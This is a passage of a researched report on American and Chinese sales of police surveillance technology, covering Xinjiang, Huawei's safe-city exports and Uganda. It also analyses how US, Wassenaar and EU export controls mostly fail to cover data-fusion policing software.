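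In nine months of 2017 and 2018, Urumqi police searched about 1.2 million phones for files on a master list of banned material. Human Rights Watch (2023), using a database that The Intercept had obtained, found matches on about 1,400 phones, or roughly one in 860. Of the matching files, 57% appeared to be common religious material, such as readings from the Quran.

Officers' reports show that an alert could lead to surveillance of someone the police did not suspect. In 2018 the platform told an Urumqi precinct to investigate a chat group that offered free travel. The police found one man, who had no criminal record and had never heard of the group. They wrote that they did not suspect him, but they confiscated his phone and assigned officials to watch his household, apparently because of his sister's religious activities. In one week the police of another precinct, which had about 30,000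 residents, searched 2,057 people's phones, ran facial recognition on 935 people and reported no suspects.

Human checks did little to correct the software. An official told Human Rights Watch that quotas led his colleagues to arrest people at random, including drunks and people who argued with neighbours. Later, when officers had too many tasks to manage, they asked leading questions and recorded that all was well. Human review could therefore approve too many detentions one year and miss nearly everything the next. Nureli Abliz, a former engineer for the Xinjiang government, told the AP that officers were told "computers cannot lie". At least once, a bug wrongly rated hundreds of people high-risk, and Landasoft's engineers had to rush to fix it so that those people could go free.

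### The companies' replies

IBM called any past dealings with Chinese government agencies "old, stale interactions". It said it had obeyed the law and could not control any misuse of old systems. But IBM's 2009 pamphlet marketed its products as a way to keep order after the riots, which weakens the last point. IBM suspended business with Huadi in 2019. Maintenance contracts for older IBM, Dell, HP, Cisco, Oracle and Microsoft products remain common in Chinese policing, often through other companies.

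Dell and its then subsidiary VMware sold to police or their data suppliers in Tibet and Xinjiang as late as 2022. Dell said it carried out "rigorous due diligence" on export rules. Microsoft found no evidence that it had knowingly sold to the military or police as part of the Golden Shield updates. Amazon Web Services said Landasoft had briefly used very limited cloud services, but not for the software used in the Xinjiang crackdown. Nvidia said it does not work with Chinese police now but did not address the past. Oracle did not comment on the record.

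Four lawyers told the AP that the sales might have gone against at least the spirit of the export rules. The companies denied this. Raj Bhala, a trade law specialist at the University of Kansas, said that without more facts he could speak only of "possible violations." The AP did not show that any company had broken the law.

### Why the Tiananmen limits missed software

The United States had restricted exports to Chinese police since June 1989, when the army killed hundreds and possibly thousands of people around Beijing's Tiananmen Square. In February 1990 Congress put the sanctions into law. One clause suspended licences to export crime control and detection equipment to China. The suspension could end only if the president reported that China had made progress on political reform or that ending it was in the national interest.

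The clause relied on the crime-control list that had grown out of the 1978 amendment. Exporters needed a licence to ship the handcuffs, shields and batons on that list, and the government stopped issuing those licences. Databases and programs for drawing network charts were not on the list, so the suspension did not cover them. The rules covered fingerprint recognition systems, but companies could still sell equipment to store, process and compare prints. Burke, Kang and Tau (2025), in *The U.S. keeps warning about China's surveillance tech threat*, report that officials warned sex shops about shipping novelty gold handcuffs to China while American companies supplied servers and software to Chinese police.

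The China law named products, whereas President Reagan's order on South Africa only a few years earlier, in 1985, had named the buyers.

Officials who later ran export controls defended the gap on practical grounds. Eric Hirschhorn, who headed the Commerce Department's export control office under President Obama, asked whether the United States should stop selling computers to China because one in 10,000 might store data about a dissident. Kevin Wolf, an assistant secretary at the same department, drafted a rule on surveillance equipment in 2016 and struggled because nearly all uses of cameras and facial recognition are harmless. These objections are strong against banning a product but weaker against banning sales to particular buyers, since a rule aimed at police bureaux would not affect ordinary customers. Such a rule would still have to cover resellers such as Landasoft, and police can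 also obtain data from a phone company or civilian ministry that bought its computers legally.

### Five administrations

The AP's October 2025 follow-up adds that the US government often helped with the sales. In 2004 the Commerce Department's export promotion service invited American companies to show their products at a Chinese security exposition. In 2007 the department offered a $35 online seminar on selling to the Chinese security market. Jon Huntsman, the ambassador to China, led a trade mission to Xinjiang in 2010, a year after the riots. In 2015 the State Department drafted a plan for joint work on "smart cities" that included research on crime.

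Lawmakers introduced bills in 2006, 2007, 2009, 2011 and 2013 to close the gap in the Tiananmen limits, and all failed. The Commerce Department considered tighter rules under Bush, Obama and Biden but did not adopt most of them. The biggest change came in 2019 and 2020, when President Trump's first administration sanctioned Chinese officials and surveillance companies over Xinjiang, and sales slowed. In August 2025 his second administration agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell advanced chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue.

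Burke and Kang's team also found that technology and telecoms companies had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over two decades on lobbyists who worked on China trade bills, among other subjects. Disclosure forms do not divide the money by bill, so the amount spent on lobbying about surveillance is unknown. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Representative Chris Smith, a Republican, both blame the industry's influence. The objections Wolf and Hirschhorn raised would have made such a rule hard to write even without lobbying.

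### Safe cities and the loans behind them

Police contracts helped Chinese companies improve. The economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that facial recognition companies whose government contracts gave them access to large amounts of surveillance video later developed more software, including products for private customers. By the mid-2010s, companies such as Huawei, ZTE, Hikvision and Dahua were selling widely abroad.

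Chinese companies' best-known package is the "safe city", which combines street cameras and number plate readers with a data network and a police command centre. Software compares faces and plates with a watchlist and shows officers where a match occurred. Many packages also include ordinary emergency call handling and police radios, which is one reason mayors and interior ministers like them.

Some of these exports depend on American infrastructure. Hikvision and Dahua, both under US sanctions since 2019, advertise networked surveillance services abroad that use Amazon's cloud. Hikvision also says customers can install its HikCentral platform on Microsoft's Azure, but Microsoft denied providing services to Hikvision.

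Governments often borrow to buy Chinese surveillance technology. *AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa* (2026), the law firm CMS's summary of a report by the Institute of Development Studies in Britain, says that 11 African governments have spent more than $2 billion on Chinese-built systems. Nigeria spent $470 million, Mauritius $456 million and Kenya $219 million. Much of the money came from cheap Chinese loans that the borrower had to spend on equipment from Chinese suppliers. None of the 11 governments assessed the human rights risks first.

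A large total can include a system that does not work. The Nigerian figure closely matches the price of a camera and communications network that ZTE agreed to build in 2010, financed mostly by a loan from China's Export-Import Bank. Nigerian lawmakers later demanded an investigation because the cameras were not working, but the country still had to repay the loan.

### Police training

Xi announced the Global Security Initiative, a programme of security cooperation with other states, in April 2022. In a paper published in February 2023, the Chinese government offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. In September 2024 the public security minister, Wang Xiaohong, said China had trained 2,700 foreign law enforcement officers in the past year and would train 3,000 in the next. China was already running such courses before the initiative, and Sheena Chestnut Greitens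 and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in 2025, found that police from at least 138 countries had taken part since 2000.

In *Dark Path*, Wong and Kenley (2026) describe the initiative as an effort to export China's domestic security model. Course lists only partly support that claim. They include subjects such as riot control, forensics and drug investigations, but rarely show what software the officers used or what they did with the training at home.

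Solomon Islands signed a security agreement with China in 2022, and Chinese police have trained its officers since then. In September 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese police were introducing villages there to the "Fengqiao" model, a Mao-era practice of having residents watch and report on one another, and had collected fingerprints and household details. Police can do this kind of registration with a notebook, so export licensing would not prevent it.

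### Uganda

The best-documented abuse involving a Chinese supplier took place in Uganda. In August 2019 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan intelligence officers read the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, a singer who had become a leading opposition politician. The officers had tried for days with Israeli spyware and failed, but with the technicians' help they got into one of Wine's chat groups within two days, learned of his plans for rallies, and arrested him and dozens of supporters. The newspaper found no evidence that Huawei's executives in China knew about this or that its products had special features for spying. Huawei and the Ugandan government denied the report.

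The safe city system played no part in that episode. In November 2020, police arrested Wine during his presidential campaign, and at least 54 people died in the protests and crackdown that followed. Police arrested more than 800 people and said that the safe city system, a Huawei camera network with facial recognition and number plate readers, had helped them find suspects. Outsiders cannot tell how many of those arrests depended on the cameras, or how many of the suspects had committed a crime.

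### Counting the recipients

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment published the most cited count in 2019. He searched news reports, company websites and other public sources for 176 countries and recorded whether each government used AI surveillance and which suppliers it bought from. The same year, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counted only Huawei's safe city agreements. Greitens's 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution covered any Chinese surveillance or public security platform. Beraja, Yang, Yuchtman and Andrew Kao collected export deals for facial recognition between 2008 and 2021.

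| Study | Result | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Feldstein | 75 of 176 countries use AI surveillance; Chinese companies supply 63 and US companies 32 | Records whether a system exists, not its size or how police use it |
| CSIS | 73 agreements in 52 countries | One company; a signed deal may never operate |
| Greitens | At least 80 countries since 2008 | Broad category; one small project counts as much as a national system |
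| Beraja and co-authors | 201 Chinese export deals, 128 American | One technology; counts deals, not cameras or money |

Huawei claimed in its 2018 annual report to serve over 700 cities in more than 100 countries and regions, far more than CSIS could find. Huawei had a reason to count generously, and CSIS could count only from published information, so the true figure probably lies between the two counts. Feldstein's 2022 update found AI surveillance in 97 of 179 countries, but part of the increase from the earlier count may reflect better reporting.

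All four studies measure how widely the technology has spread, not how often it is abused. Feldstein's index counts a camera network in London the same way as one in Kampala. Of the countries it covers, 51% of advanced democracies had AI surveillance, compared with 37% of closed autocracies.

### Do the cameras reduce crime?

Suppliers say these systems reduce crime. Huawei reported that crime fell by 46% in 2015 in the areas of Kenya its system covered. CSIS compared this with Kenyan police figures and found a smaller fall that year in Nairobi and Mombasa, followed by a rise. Neither set of figures can isolate the effect of the cameras, because Kenya was also hiring police officers and fighting the terrorist group al-Shabaab. The African study found no compelling evidence of an effect and reported that the footage had led to few successful prosecutions.

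The evidence for ordinary cameras is better. Eric Piza and colleagues (2019) reviewed 40 years of evaluations, mostly from Britain and the United States, and found 13% less crime on average in places with cameras than in comparison areas. The effect was strongest in car parks, and they found no significant effect on violent crime. Cameras that staff watched live reduced crime more than those that only recorded. A safe city system in a country with few trained operators may therefore reduce crime by less than 13%.

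In another paper, Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest, and that places with more of it then had fewer protests in weather that would otherwise have favoured them. Chinese police can detain protesters with little restraint, so the finding may not hold elsewhere. But it fits what Ugandan police said about using their cameras after the 2020 demonstrations.

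### Will Chinese suppliers fill any gap?

American companies argue that refusing to sell only helps foreign rivals. Nvidia made this argument about computing exports in 2025, and it also applies to police software. Landasoft's experience supports it, since the company had a replacement for i2 ready within about a year of losing IBM as a partner. Chinese companies have since built on American technology and in some cases replaced it. CMS also lists competitors from South Korea, Russia, the United Arab Emirates, Israel and France.

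A firm refusal to sell in the early 2000s would probably have delayed the Golden Shield, though nobody can say for how long. Valentin Weber, who studied American technology in Chinese policing for the German Council on Foreign Relations, told the AP that China's own capability had been "close to zero". Engineers said the police could not replace foreign software even during the Xinjiang crackdown, because of its performance and because the existing systems were American. Landasoft itself bought software from the US company Pivotal and opened Amazon and Microsoft cloud accounts in 2018. By 2019, Chinese companies could supply cameras and link analysis themselves, but they still relied on Intel and Nvidia chips.

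Substitution therefore depends on the product, and "any gap" is an overstatement. It is most plausible for link analysis and cameras sold today, and least plausible for advanced chips and large cloud services. A refusal can also be worthwhile without stopping the buyer completely, contrary to the argument's assumption. A replacement can cost more, arrive later or work less well, and a company that declines a sale avoids helping with the abuse whatever its competitors do.

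### Does demand or strategy drive the spread?

Greitens argues that demand from recipient governments explains much of the spread. These governments want to reduce crime, host major events, look modern or watch their opponents, and Chinese companies offer a complete package at a price they can afford. Critics of China tend to describe the exports as a plan to spread authoritarian rule. The best response depends on which view is right, because a government that seeks out surveillance will find another supplier, while one that accepts it to get a loan might accept other aid instead.

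In 2019, 86 of the 176 countries Feldstein studied belonged to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas infrastructure projects. AI surveillance was about as common among members (36 countries, or 42%) as among the other 90 countries (39, or 43%). But members were more likely to have Chinese suppliers, which were present in all 36 members with AI surveillance and in 27 of the 39 other countries that had it. The comparison is imperfect because the non-members include many rich democracies that could pay for these systems without help. Feldstein notes that Chinese loans gave countries such as Kenya, Laos and Uganda technology that they might not otherwise have obtained.

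Trade research also suggests that demand from importing governments drives these sales. Beraja and co-authors found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import facial recognition from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. They found no such pattern in imports from the United States or in imports of other advanced Chinese technologies. The timing suggests that worried governments sought the technology, since a supplier following a fixed plan would have little reason to time its sales to each customer's protests. Chinese officials may also have offered help when an ally was in trouble. The imports coincided with weaker democratic institutions, but the data cannot show whether the technology caused the decline or both resulted from the same government's decisions.

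Demand therefore seems to better explain which governments want these systems and when they buy them, while China's loans help determine which governments can afford them and whose equipment they get. In Uganda, the officers had already bought Israeli spyware when they asked Huawei's technicians for help.

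## Export controls on surveillance software, 2013 to 2026

US limits on sales to Chinese police applied only to listed products, such as handcuffs and fingerprint readers, so they missed databases and link analysis software. Since 2013, governments have added some surveillance software to their control lists and written new rules about who may receive it. Most of the additions are tools that break into devices or intercept communications. A platform that merges records a government already holds can usually be exported without meaningful review, unless the buyer or an added function brings it under another rule.

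### How software comes under control

A list-based control requires a licence for any product that fits a listed description, while a catch-all control requires one because of the end use or end user, even if the product is not listed. eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* explains that software subject to the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) but not covered by any entry is designated EAR99. Exporters can send EAR99 software to most buyers without a licence.

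Many of the descriptions in export control lists come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agrees common lists of military and dual-use items. Each member writes the lists into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. Its members include Russia but not China.

Three tests decide many cases:

- **Specially designed.** Under the US definition, the product's development must have given it properties that are "peculiarly responsible" for the listed function. A program that police merely find useful does not qualify.
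- **Required.** This test applies to technology, meaning information such as plans, instructions and technical help. A control covers only the part that a product needs to reach the listed performance.
- **Public domain.** Software and information that anyone can obtain without restriction are generally exempt. The passenger-screening program GTAS, whose source code US customs publishes, is an example.

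In a 2026 Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) analysis of these tests, Kolja Brockmann found that states differ in how strictly they apply "specially designed", so the same program may need a licence from one member but not from another.

### Wassenaar's entries of 2013 and 2019

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control exports of tools that create, deliver or operate "intrusion software", which defeats a device's protections to extract data or change how a program runs. Britain had proposed that entry, and France proposed another on internet surveillance after the French company Amesys had supplied a monitoring system to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya.

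The internet entry, numbered 5A001.j, is narrow. Akin Gump's *New Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2022) reprints the US text, under which a system must do all of the following:

- work on a carrier-class network, such as a national internet backbone
- analyse traffic at the level of applications such as email
- extract content and metadata (data about a message, such as sender and time)
- index what it extracts
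- search by "hard selectors", such as a person's name, phone number or email address
- map a person's or group's network of contacts

The entry covers only systems that have all of these functions. But US exporters cannot avoid the control by shipping a system in pieces. According to the Federal Register (2015) notice that first proposed the US version of the entry, the EAR also bar exporters from sending equipment that they intend to be part of such a system.

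The United States took more than eight years to put the 2013 entries into force. Its 2015 proposal would have treated proprietary research on software vulnerabilities as controlled technology. Google and many security researchers objected that they might need a licence to report a flaw to a foreign colleague. American negotiators went back to Wassenaar, which in 2017 exempted disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to cyberattacks. The US rule took effect in March 2022. That May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, settled the terms of an exception that lets companies send the items to most destinations without applying for a licence. The exception is much tighter for government customers in countries that worry US officials.

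Wassenaar's 2019 entry, 5D001.e, comes closer to covering police analysis software. It covers software specially designed for law enforcement that searches communications by hard selector and then maps a target's contacts or tracks a target's movements. But it applies only if the data comes from a phone company through a "handover interface", the connection police use to request intercepts and the company uses to deliver them. The United States adopted the entry in October 2020.

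Whether the entry covers a piece of software can therefore depend on where the data comes from. A police monitoring room that receives calls the way Colombia's Esperanza system does could need software that fits the entry. If an officer instead copies call records onto a disk and loads them into a general fusion platform, the platform can draw much the same chart of contacts without a handover interface.

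Amending these lists has become harder because Wassenaar decides by consensus, and its members have struggled to agree on major additions since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The United States and its allies have responded with matching national controls on items such as quantum computers. The United States also planned to control surveillance equipment. *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), from the trade publication Export Compliance Daily, reported that the Commerce Department aimed to issue a rule by July 2025 covering certain telecommunications network surveillance systems worldwide. A year later, *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, from the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reported that the department had moved the rule to its long-term list and did not expect to act on it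 within 12 months.

### US rules since 2020

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long weighed human rights when reviewing licence applications for items on the crime-control list, which dates from the 1970s. In October 2020, its *Amendment to Licensing Policy for Items Controlled for Crime Control Reasons* (2020) extended that review to items that need a licence for almost any other reason. The current text, in BIS's *Control Policy*, generally favours approval unless there is civil disorder in the destination country or a risk that the buyer will use the item to violate or abuse human rights.

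The policy adds no new licence requirements and applies only when an exporter has to file an application. Officials therefore never review the human rights risks of most EAR99 software, even when the buyer is abusive.

Two older sets of controls do not cover fusion platforms either. The crime-control list includes fingerprint retrieval systems, lie detectors and related software, but has no entry for merging databases. Rules on secret listening cover devices and software "primarily useful" for surreptitious interception, and apply even to exports to Britain and Canada. One official example is a transmitter disguised as a martini olive. Software that only analyses recordings police obtained some other way does not fit the "primarily useful" description well.

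BIS came closer to controlling battlefield analysis with an emergency measure on satellite images. In January 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) placed one kind of program under a temporary classification, 0D521. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, a June 2026 copy of the official table, gives four conditions, all of which the program must meet:

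1. A user can mark objects, such as vehicles or houses, in aerial images or three-dimensional scans, to collect examples of what to look for and what to ignore.
2. The program evens out differences in scale, colour and rotation among the positive examples.
3. It trains a deep convolutional neural network, a type of image-recognition model, on the examples.
4. It uses the trained network to find similar objects in new images, partly by matching their rotation.

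The control appears to have lapsed. Items in this temporary class become EAR99 after a year unless BIS extends the classification, which it did in January 2021 and January 2022 while it sought a common control through Wassenaar. The table lists 6 January 2023 as the expiry date and shows no amendments after January 2022. An extension beyond three years would have required a published decision by the under secretary in charge, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021).

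The entry was still in print in 2026 but may not have been in force, since the same table still includes an epoxy whose expiry date passed in 2016. Even before 2023, a supplier could have avoided the control by delivering software already trained to detect vehicles without the tools for training it, because the entry covered only programs that did the training.

### Europe's test of covert surveillance

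The EU went further by including a human rights catch-all in Article 5 of its dual-use regulation, which took effect in September 2021. The article was a compromise. The European Commission and Parliament wanted both an EU list of surveillance technology and a licence requirement for unlisted items that could facilitate abuses, according to Steptoe's *New Human Rights Licensing Policy Under US Export Controls*. National governments resisted parts of the plan.

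Article 5 applies to unlisted "cyber-surveillance items". An exporter needs a licence if its national authority has told it that the item may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. An exporter that learns of such an intended use through its own checks must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. An exporter that does not check properly may therefore have nothing to report.

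A cyber-surveillance item must be specially designed for the covert surveillance of people, using data from information or telecommunications systems. The definition can in principle include software that only analyses such data without intercepting any.

In October 2024 the Commission published non-binding guidelines on these terms. They treat surveillance as covert when the people affected are not evidently aware of it and so cannot avoid it or adjust their behaviour. A visible street camera can still be part of covert surveillance if the authorities use its footage for purposes that passers-by do not know about. The product must have been designed mainly for covert surveillance, but it can have other uses. The guidelines mention facial and emotion recognition applied to stored video as technology that could qualify.

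A fusion platform can easily meet the covert part of this test, since people rarely know that police have merged their vehicle, phone and checkpoint records. The main purpose is harder to prove, because a supplier that also sells its product to hospitals and banks can say that it designed a general data tool. That defence is much weaker for a company that builds a police edition with watchlists, suspicion scores and alerts.

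### Intelligence analysis, training and other services

One entry in the ITAR, the US rules for military exports, can apply directly to intelligence analysis. Category XI(b) covers systems and software specially designed for intelligence purposes that collect signals from the electromagnetic spectrum or "analyze and produce information from" them. It applies to signals carried by any medium, including cable and radio.

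A 2014 revision dropped the words on analysis, and the State Department then realised that exporters might think it had stopped controlling intelligence-analytics software. It restored the words temporarily in July 2015 and has renewed them ever since. The latest renewal, in the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2026), runs to 30 August 2028.

This entry covers a program that an intelligence agency commissioned to sort intercepted radio traffic. It probably doesn't cover a general platform that also holds some intercepts, because that platform was not specially designed for intelligence work. A military edition with ready-made tools for signals data falls between the two. Other military entries can cover targeting products, since Wassenaar's munitions list includes target acquisition systems and data fusion equipment specially designed for military use. The ITAR's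 controls on defence services can also cover assistance and training, even if the supplier sends no software.

Civilian and dual-use export rules rarely cover technical assistance. EU law requires a licence for it only when the assistance concerns a listed item and the authority has told the provider of a link to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Germany also controls some assistance with telecommunications surveillance. In the United States, the Export Administration Regulations restrict what Americans may do for certain foreign users, including military intelligence bodies in China, Russia and several other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security added the military intelligence restriction in January 2021. It covers support such as contract work even when no American product is involved, but it does not cover support for ordinary police.

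### One platform, every test

Suppose an American company sells a fusion platform to a foreign interior ministry. The platform imports vehicle registers, phone subscriber lists and checkpoint logs, matches records to individuals, maps their contacts and gives each person a suspicion score. The company sells the same core product to banks. The table compares installing the software on the ministry's own servers with hosting it on the supplier's servers in the United States, where the ministry uses it through a web browser.

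| Test | Delivered copy | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion tools | Escapes: it does not break into devices | Escapes |
| Internet surveillance, 5A001.j | Escapes: it reads files, not traffic on a national network | Escapes |
| Police monitoring, 5D001.e | Escapes, unless a module uses a phone company's handover interface | Probably escapes even with the module |
| Secret interception | Escapes: it analyses data but does not intercept it | Escapes |
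| Crime control | Escapes, unless a module matches fingerprints | Probably escapes even with the module |
| Encryption | Caught, but an exception usually makes an application unnecessary | Probably escapes |
| Satellite image software, 0D521 | Escapes: the control has apparently lapsed | Escapes |
| ITAR Category XI(b) | Escapes, unless the supplier builds a version to analyse signals for intelligence | That version could involve a controlled defence service |
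| Military intelligence users in certain countries | Caught, even as EAR99 | Caught as support by Americans |
| Entity List | Caught if the ministry is on the list | Uncertain; Treasury sanctions may forbid the service |
| US human rights review | Applies only if another rule requires an application | Applies only if another rule requires an application |
| EU Article 5, for a European supplier | Depends on the main design purpose and the warning or knowledge of abuse | Unsettled |

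Exporters need a licence to send specified items, often including EAR99 items, to foreign organisations on the Entity List. An ordinary interior ministry is seldom on the list, so the plain platform would usually leave the United States without anyone in government considering how the ministry treats suspects.

Most surveillance platforms encrypt the data they hold, and the United States requires a licence to export encryption products to any country except Canada. A platform can therefore be on the control list because of its encryption, a reason unrelated to surveillance. But a broad exception covers most commercial software, and exporters who use it do not have to submit the licence application that would have triggered a human rights review.

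Whether an export needs a licence depends more on its modules than on the platform's power to profile people. If the ministry orders fingerprint matching, the company may have to apply for a licence, and officials can then consider the risk of abuse. But the company could instead deliver only the core product, which produces the merged files and suspicion scores, and a local contractor could then connect a fingerprint system. The false alarm in the Varga example required no controlled module.

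The entries for the hosted service rest largely on the 2014 BIS opinion that using a program in the cloud is not an export of software. Small design choices could still make the supplier an exporter. It exports a copy if it installs the program in a data centre in the customer's country. An app that officers download to their phones is also an export, although perhaps an uncontrolled one. European law is less clear because its definition of export includes making software available electronically to people outside the EU, and authorities can disagree about whether that covers use through a browser.

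### The July 2024 proposals

In July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring a licence to send any item on the Commerce Control List to a "foreign-security end user", a category that covers police and security services. The rule would have applied to countries under a US arms embargo and those that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism. Applications that posed an unacceptable risk of human rights abuse would have faced a presumption of denial.

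The definition included government bodies at any level with power to arrest, detain, monitor, search or use force, and others that perform these functions for them. BIS's examples were analytic and data centres, forensic laboratories, prisons and re-education facilities. The definition excluded civilian fire, ambulance and rescue services.

The rule was limited to listed items, so most EAR99 software would have fallen outside it unless BIS gave specific notice. The fusion platform would probably have been covered because of its encryption, since the proposal removed every licence exception but one for certain government transactions. A hosted service would still have been harder to control. BIS also proposed to control Americans' support for security forces, but only forces it had named on the Entity List with a special footnote.

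The choice of countries mattered just as much. The controls covered China but not Uganda, Colombia or Mexico, even though police or intelligence bodies in all three had been involved in documented abuses or serious leaks.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed adding facial recognition to the crime-control list. It described the target as systems specially designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning, but the draft entry listed "facial recognition systems" and software for matching faces. The draft exempted products that only detect a person or verify a user, such as the lock on a phone or car. A supplier could still have read the entry as covering far more than crowd scanners, including software that searches a police photo archive.

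A separate proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), dealt with military and intelligence users. It would have extended existing controls to intelligence bodies in many more countries, including Egypt and Saudi Arabia, and covered unlisted items too. For a plain fusion platform, this was the stronger of the two proposals. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions to Be Tightened to Aid Human Rights Efforts*, the State Department proposed at the same time to widen the ITAR's definition of defence services.

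### What happened to them

The Commerce Department's 2025 agenda included a withdrawn crime-control proposal that is easy to mistake for the facial recognition rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of the agenda, *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, says the proposal would have added and removed items controlled for crime-control reasons.

The official titles suggest a different rule. The spring 2024 agenda of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had two entries, as reproduced in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech, US Persons Controls* (2024). The first concerned human rights controls and the activities of Americans, and BIS published it as a proposed rule that July. The second was "Crime Controls for Human Rights Concerns on the Commerce Control List". By the end of the year, BIS had moved the first to the final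 rule stage but had not yet proposed the second, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech, AI Chip Rule* (2024).

The withdrawn rule appears to match the unpublished entry, based on their titles and descriptions, but the law firm's summary does not give the rule's official number. In 2020, BIS had asked the public about removing or changing crime-control limits on several items, whereas the July 2024 proposal did not include removing any.

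The published proposal was missing from the active rules in the spring 2025 agenda and had not returned by July 2026. It does not appear among the rules the department completed either. Exporters had no duty to follow it, though BIS can still revive it.

The military and intelligence rule remained formally pending. Export Compliance Daily listed it at the final-rule stage in 2025, and in July 2026, two years after the proposal, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported that the department expected to act within a year.

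### Remote access to chips

As the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it, BIS's November 2026 rule on AI chips in data centres shows a way to regulate remote use. Chinese laboratories could previously use Nvidia chips abroad without importing them. Exporters must now consider who will log in to the data centre as well as who will own the chips.

Export controls work better for chips than for police software. Few companies make advanced chips, and the chips must cross a border to reach an overseas data centre, so BIS can attach conditions to the shipment. An American analytics company can serve a foreign police force from ordinary computers in the United States without shipping anything. The Remote Access Security Act, a House bill, would give BIS clearer authority over remote access, but officials would still have to decide which software and users to control.

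The existing restriction on support for military intelligence is a closer model for controlling services to police, because it applies to the supplier's work even when nothing is shipped. Extending it to police would raise the question of which forces are dangerous enough to include, which the 2024 proposal tried to answer.

### The exporters' case against broad lists

In 2020 the US Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public whether to control more surveillance products, and received 22 comments. Eleven preferred controls on end uses and end users to longer product lists. Exporters argued that many of the products are common and have harmless uses, such as cars that recognise their owners' faces. They also argued that a list broad enough to prevent abuse would slow innovation, and that technical descriptions soon become obsolete. Other commenters replied that some governments used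 facial recognition to track people and link their actions to biometric profiles.

Former officials made a similar objection to limiting sales to Chinese police. It would apply equally to a list entry for entity resolution, which airlines and hospitals can also use. The 0D521 entry had the opposite problem, because its four conditions were so specific that a developer could design software to avoid them.

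Their argument supports rules about buyers, but BIS has not finalised the rule on police buyers that it proposed in 2024. BIS expected the rule to add fewer than 200 licence applications, which would take less than 98 hours in total to submit at its estimate of 29.4 minutes each. That figure excludes legal advice, customer checks and lost sales, which could cost a company far more than the paperwork.

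An export rule that restricts certain buyers depends on what the exporter knows, and the exporter may sell to a reseller such as Landasoft rather than directly to the police.

### Commercial data and general AI models

Much of what a modern targeting or policing system needs falls outside both kinds of rule. Brockmann explains that basic machine-learning algorithms have so many uses that they would seldom meet the "required" test, even if a finished model that relied on them needed a licence. Researchers also share many of these algorithms openly, which exempts them as public information.

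Officials can sometimes infer an AI system's purpose from its training data. Ordinary street photographs could be used to train thousands of products. If a contractor labels images of missile launchers from several angles for an army's detector, however, the labels and the choice of images are evidence of a military purpose. Brockmann notes that arms producers often commission proprietary data sets like this, which makes them easier for officials to classify. But he accepts that controls cannot cover every widely useful data set or model without seriously disrupting trade and AI development.

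Personal data that companies sell can be as useful to police as surveillance software. Export lists do not usually cover phone location records bought from a data broker, because the records are neither software nor technology for a listed product. Since April 2025, US rules have restricted bulk sales of Americans' sensitive personal data to China, Russia and a few other countries. Those rules do not protect foreigners whose own police buy their data.

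The United States created a worldwide licence requirement for the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced AI models. The requirement exempted published models and any model less capable than the best published one, so a police force could still download an open model and connect it to its own records. In May 2025, BIS officials stopped enforcing the wider rule that created the requirement, according to Reed Smith's *BIS Plans to Rescind Biden-Era AI Diffusion Rule*. The rule's text was still in the regulations in April 2026.

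### Licences, refusals and enforcement

Public figures on surveillance licences are scarce. In 2017 the Dutch news site De Correspondent and its partners asked EU governments how they had handled recent applications to export surveillance technology. Those that answered reported 317 approvals and 14 refusals, a refusal rate of about 4%. This rate does not measure the harm the rules prevented, because some companies may not have applied for sales they expected officials to reject. It also leaves out products that needed no licence.

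Governments can license dangerous sales of controlled software. In 2017 the BBC and the Danish newspaper *Dagbladet Information* reported that Denmark had licensed a subsidiary of the British company BAE Systems to sell Evident, an internet surveillance system on the export control list, to several Arab governments, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

Governments have sometimes acted after a scandal. In 2016 Italy withdrew the general export licence of the spyware company Hacking Team, which then had to seek approval for individual sales outside the EU. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with selling surveillance software to Turkey's intelligence service without a licence. Both cases concerned tools for breaking into devices. No comparable prosecution over a fusion platform is publicly known, which is unsurprising because exporters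 seldom need a licence to send one abroad.

The Entity List has produced the clearest change in a company's behaviour. By July 2024 BIS had added 103 organisations for human rights reasons, many of them in China. In February 2024 it listed Sandvine, a Canadian network company, for supplying technology that Egypt's government used for mass web monitoring and censorship. Sandvine then changed its leadership and business, left 32 countries and began leaving 24 more, and BIS removed it from the list in October. The listing worked because Sandvine depended on American products and wanted to regain access to them. A supplier with its own technology would not have that incentive.

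Outside Wassenaar, the United States announced a voluntary code of conduct on export controls and human rights in 2023, with about 24 subscribing states, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Department of Commerce Enhances Focus on Human Rights*. Under the code, governments should consider human rights abuses when they license technology, but each government decides which products need a licence.

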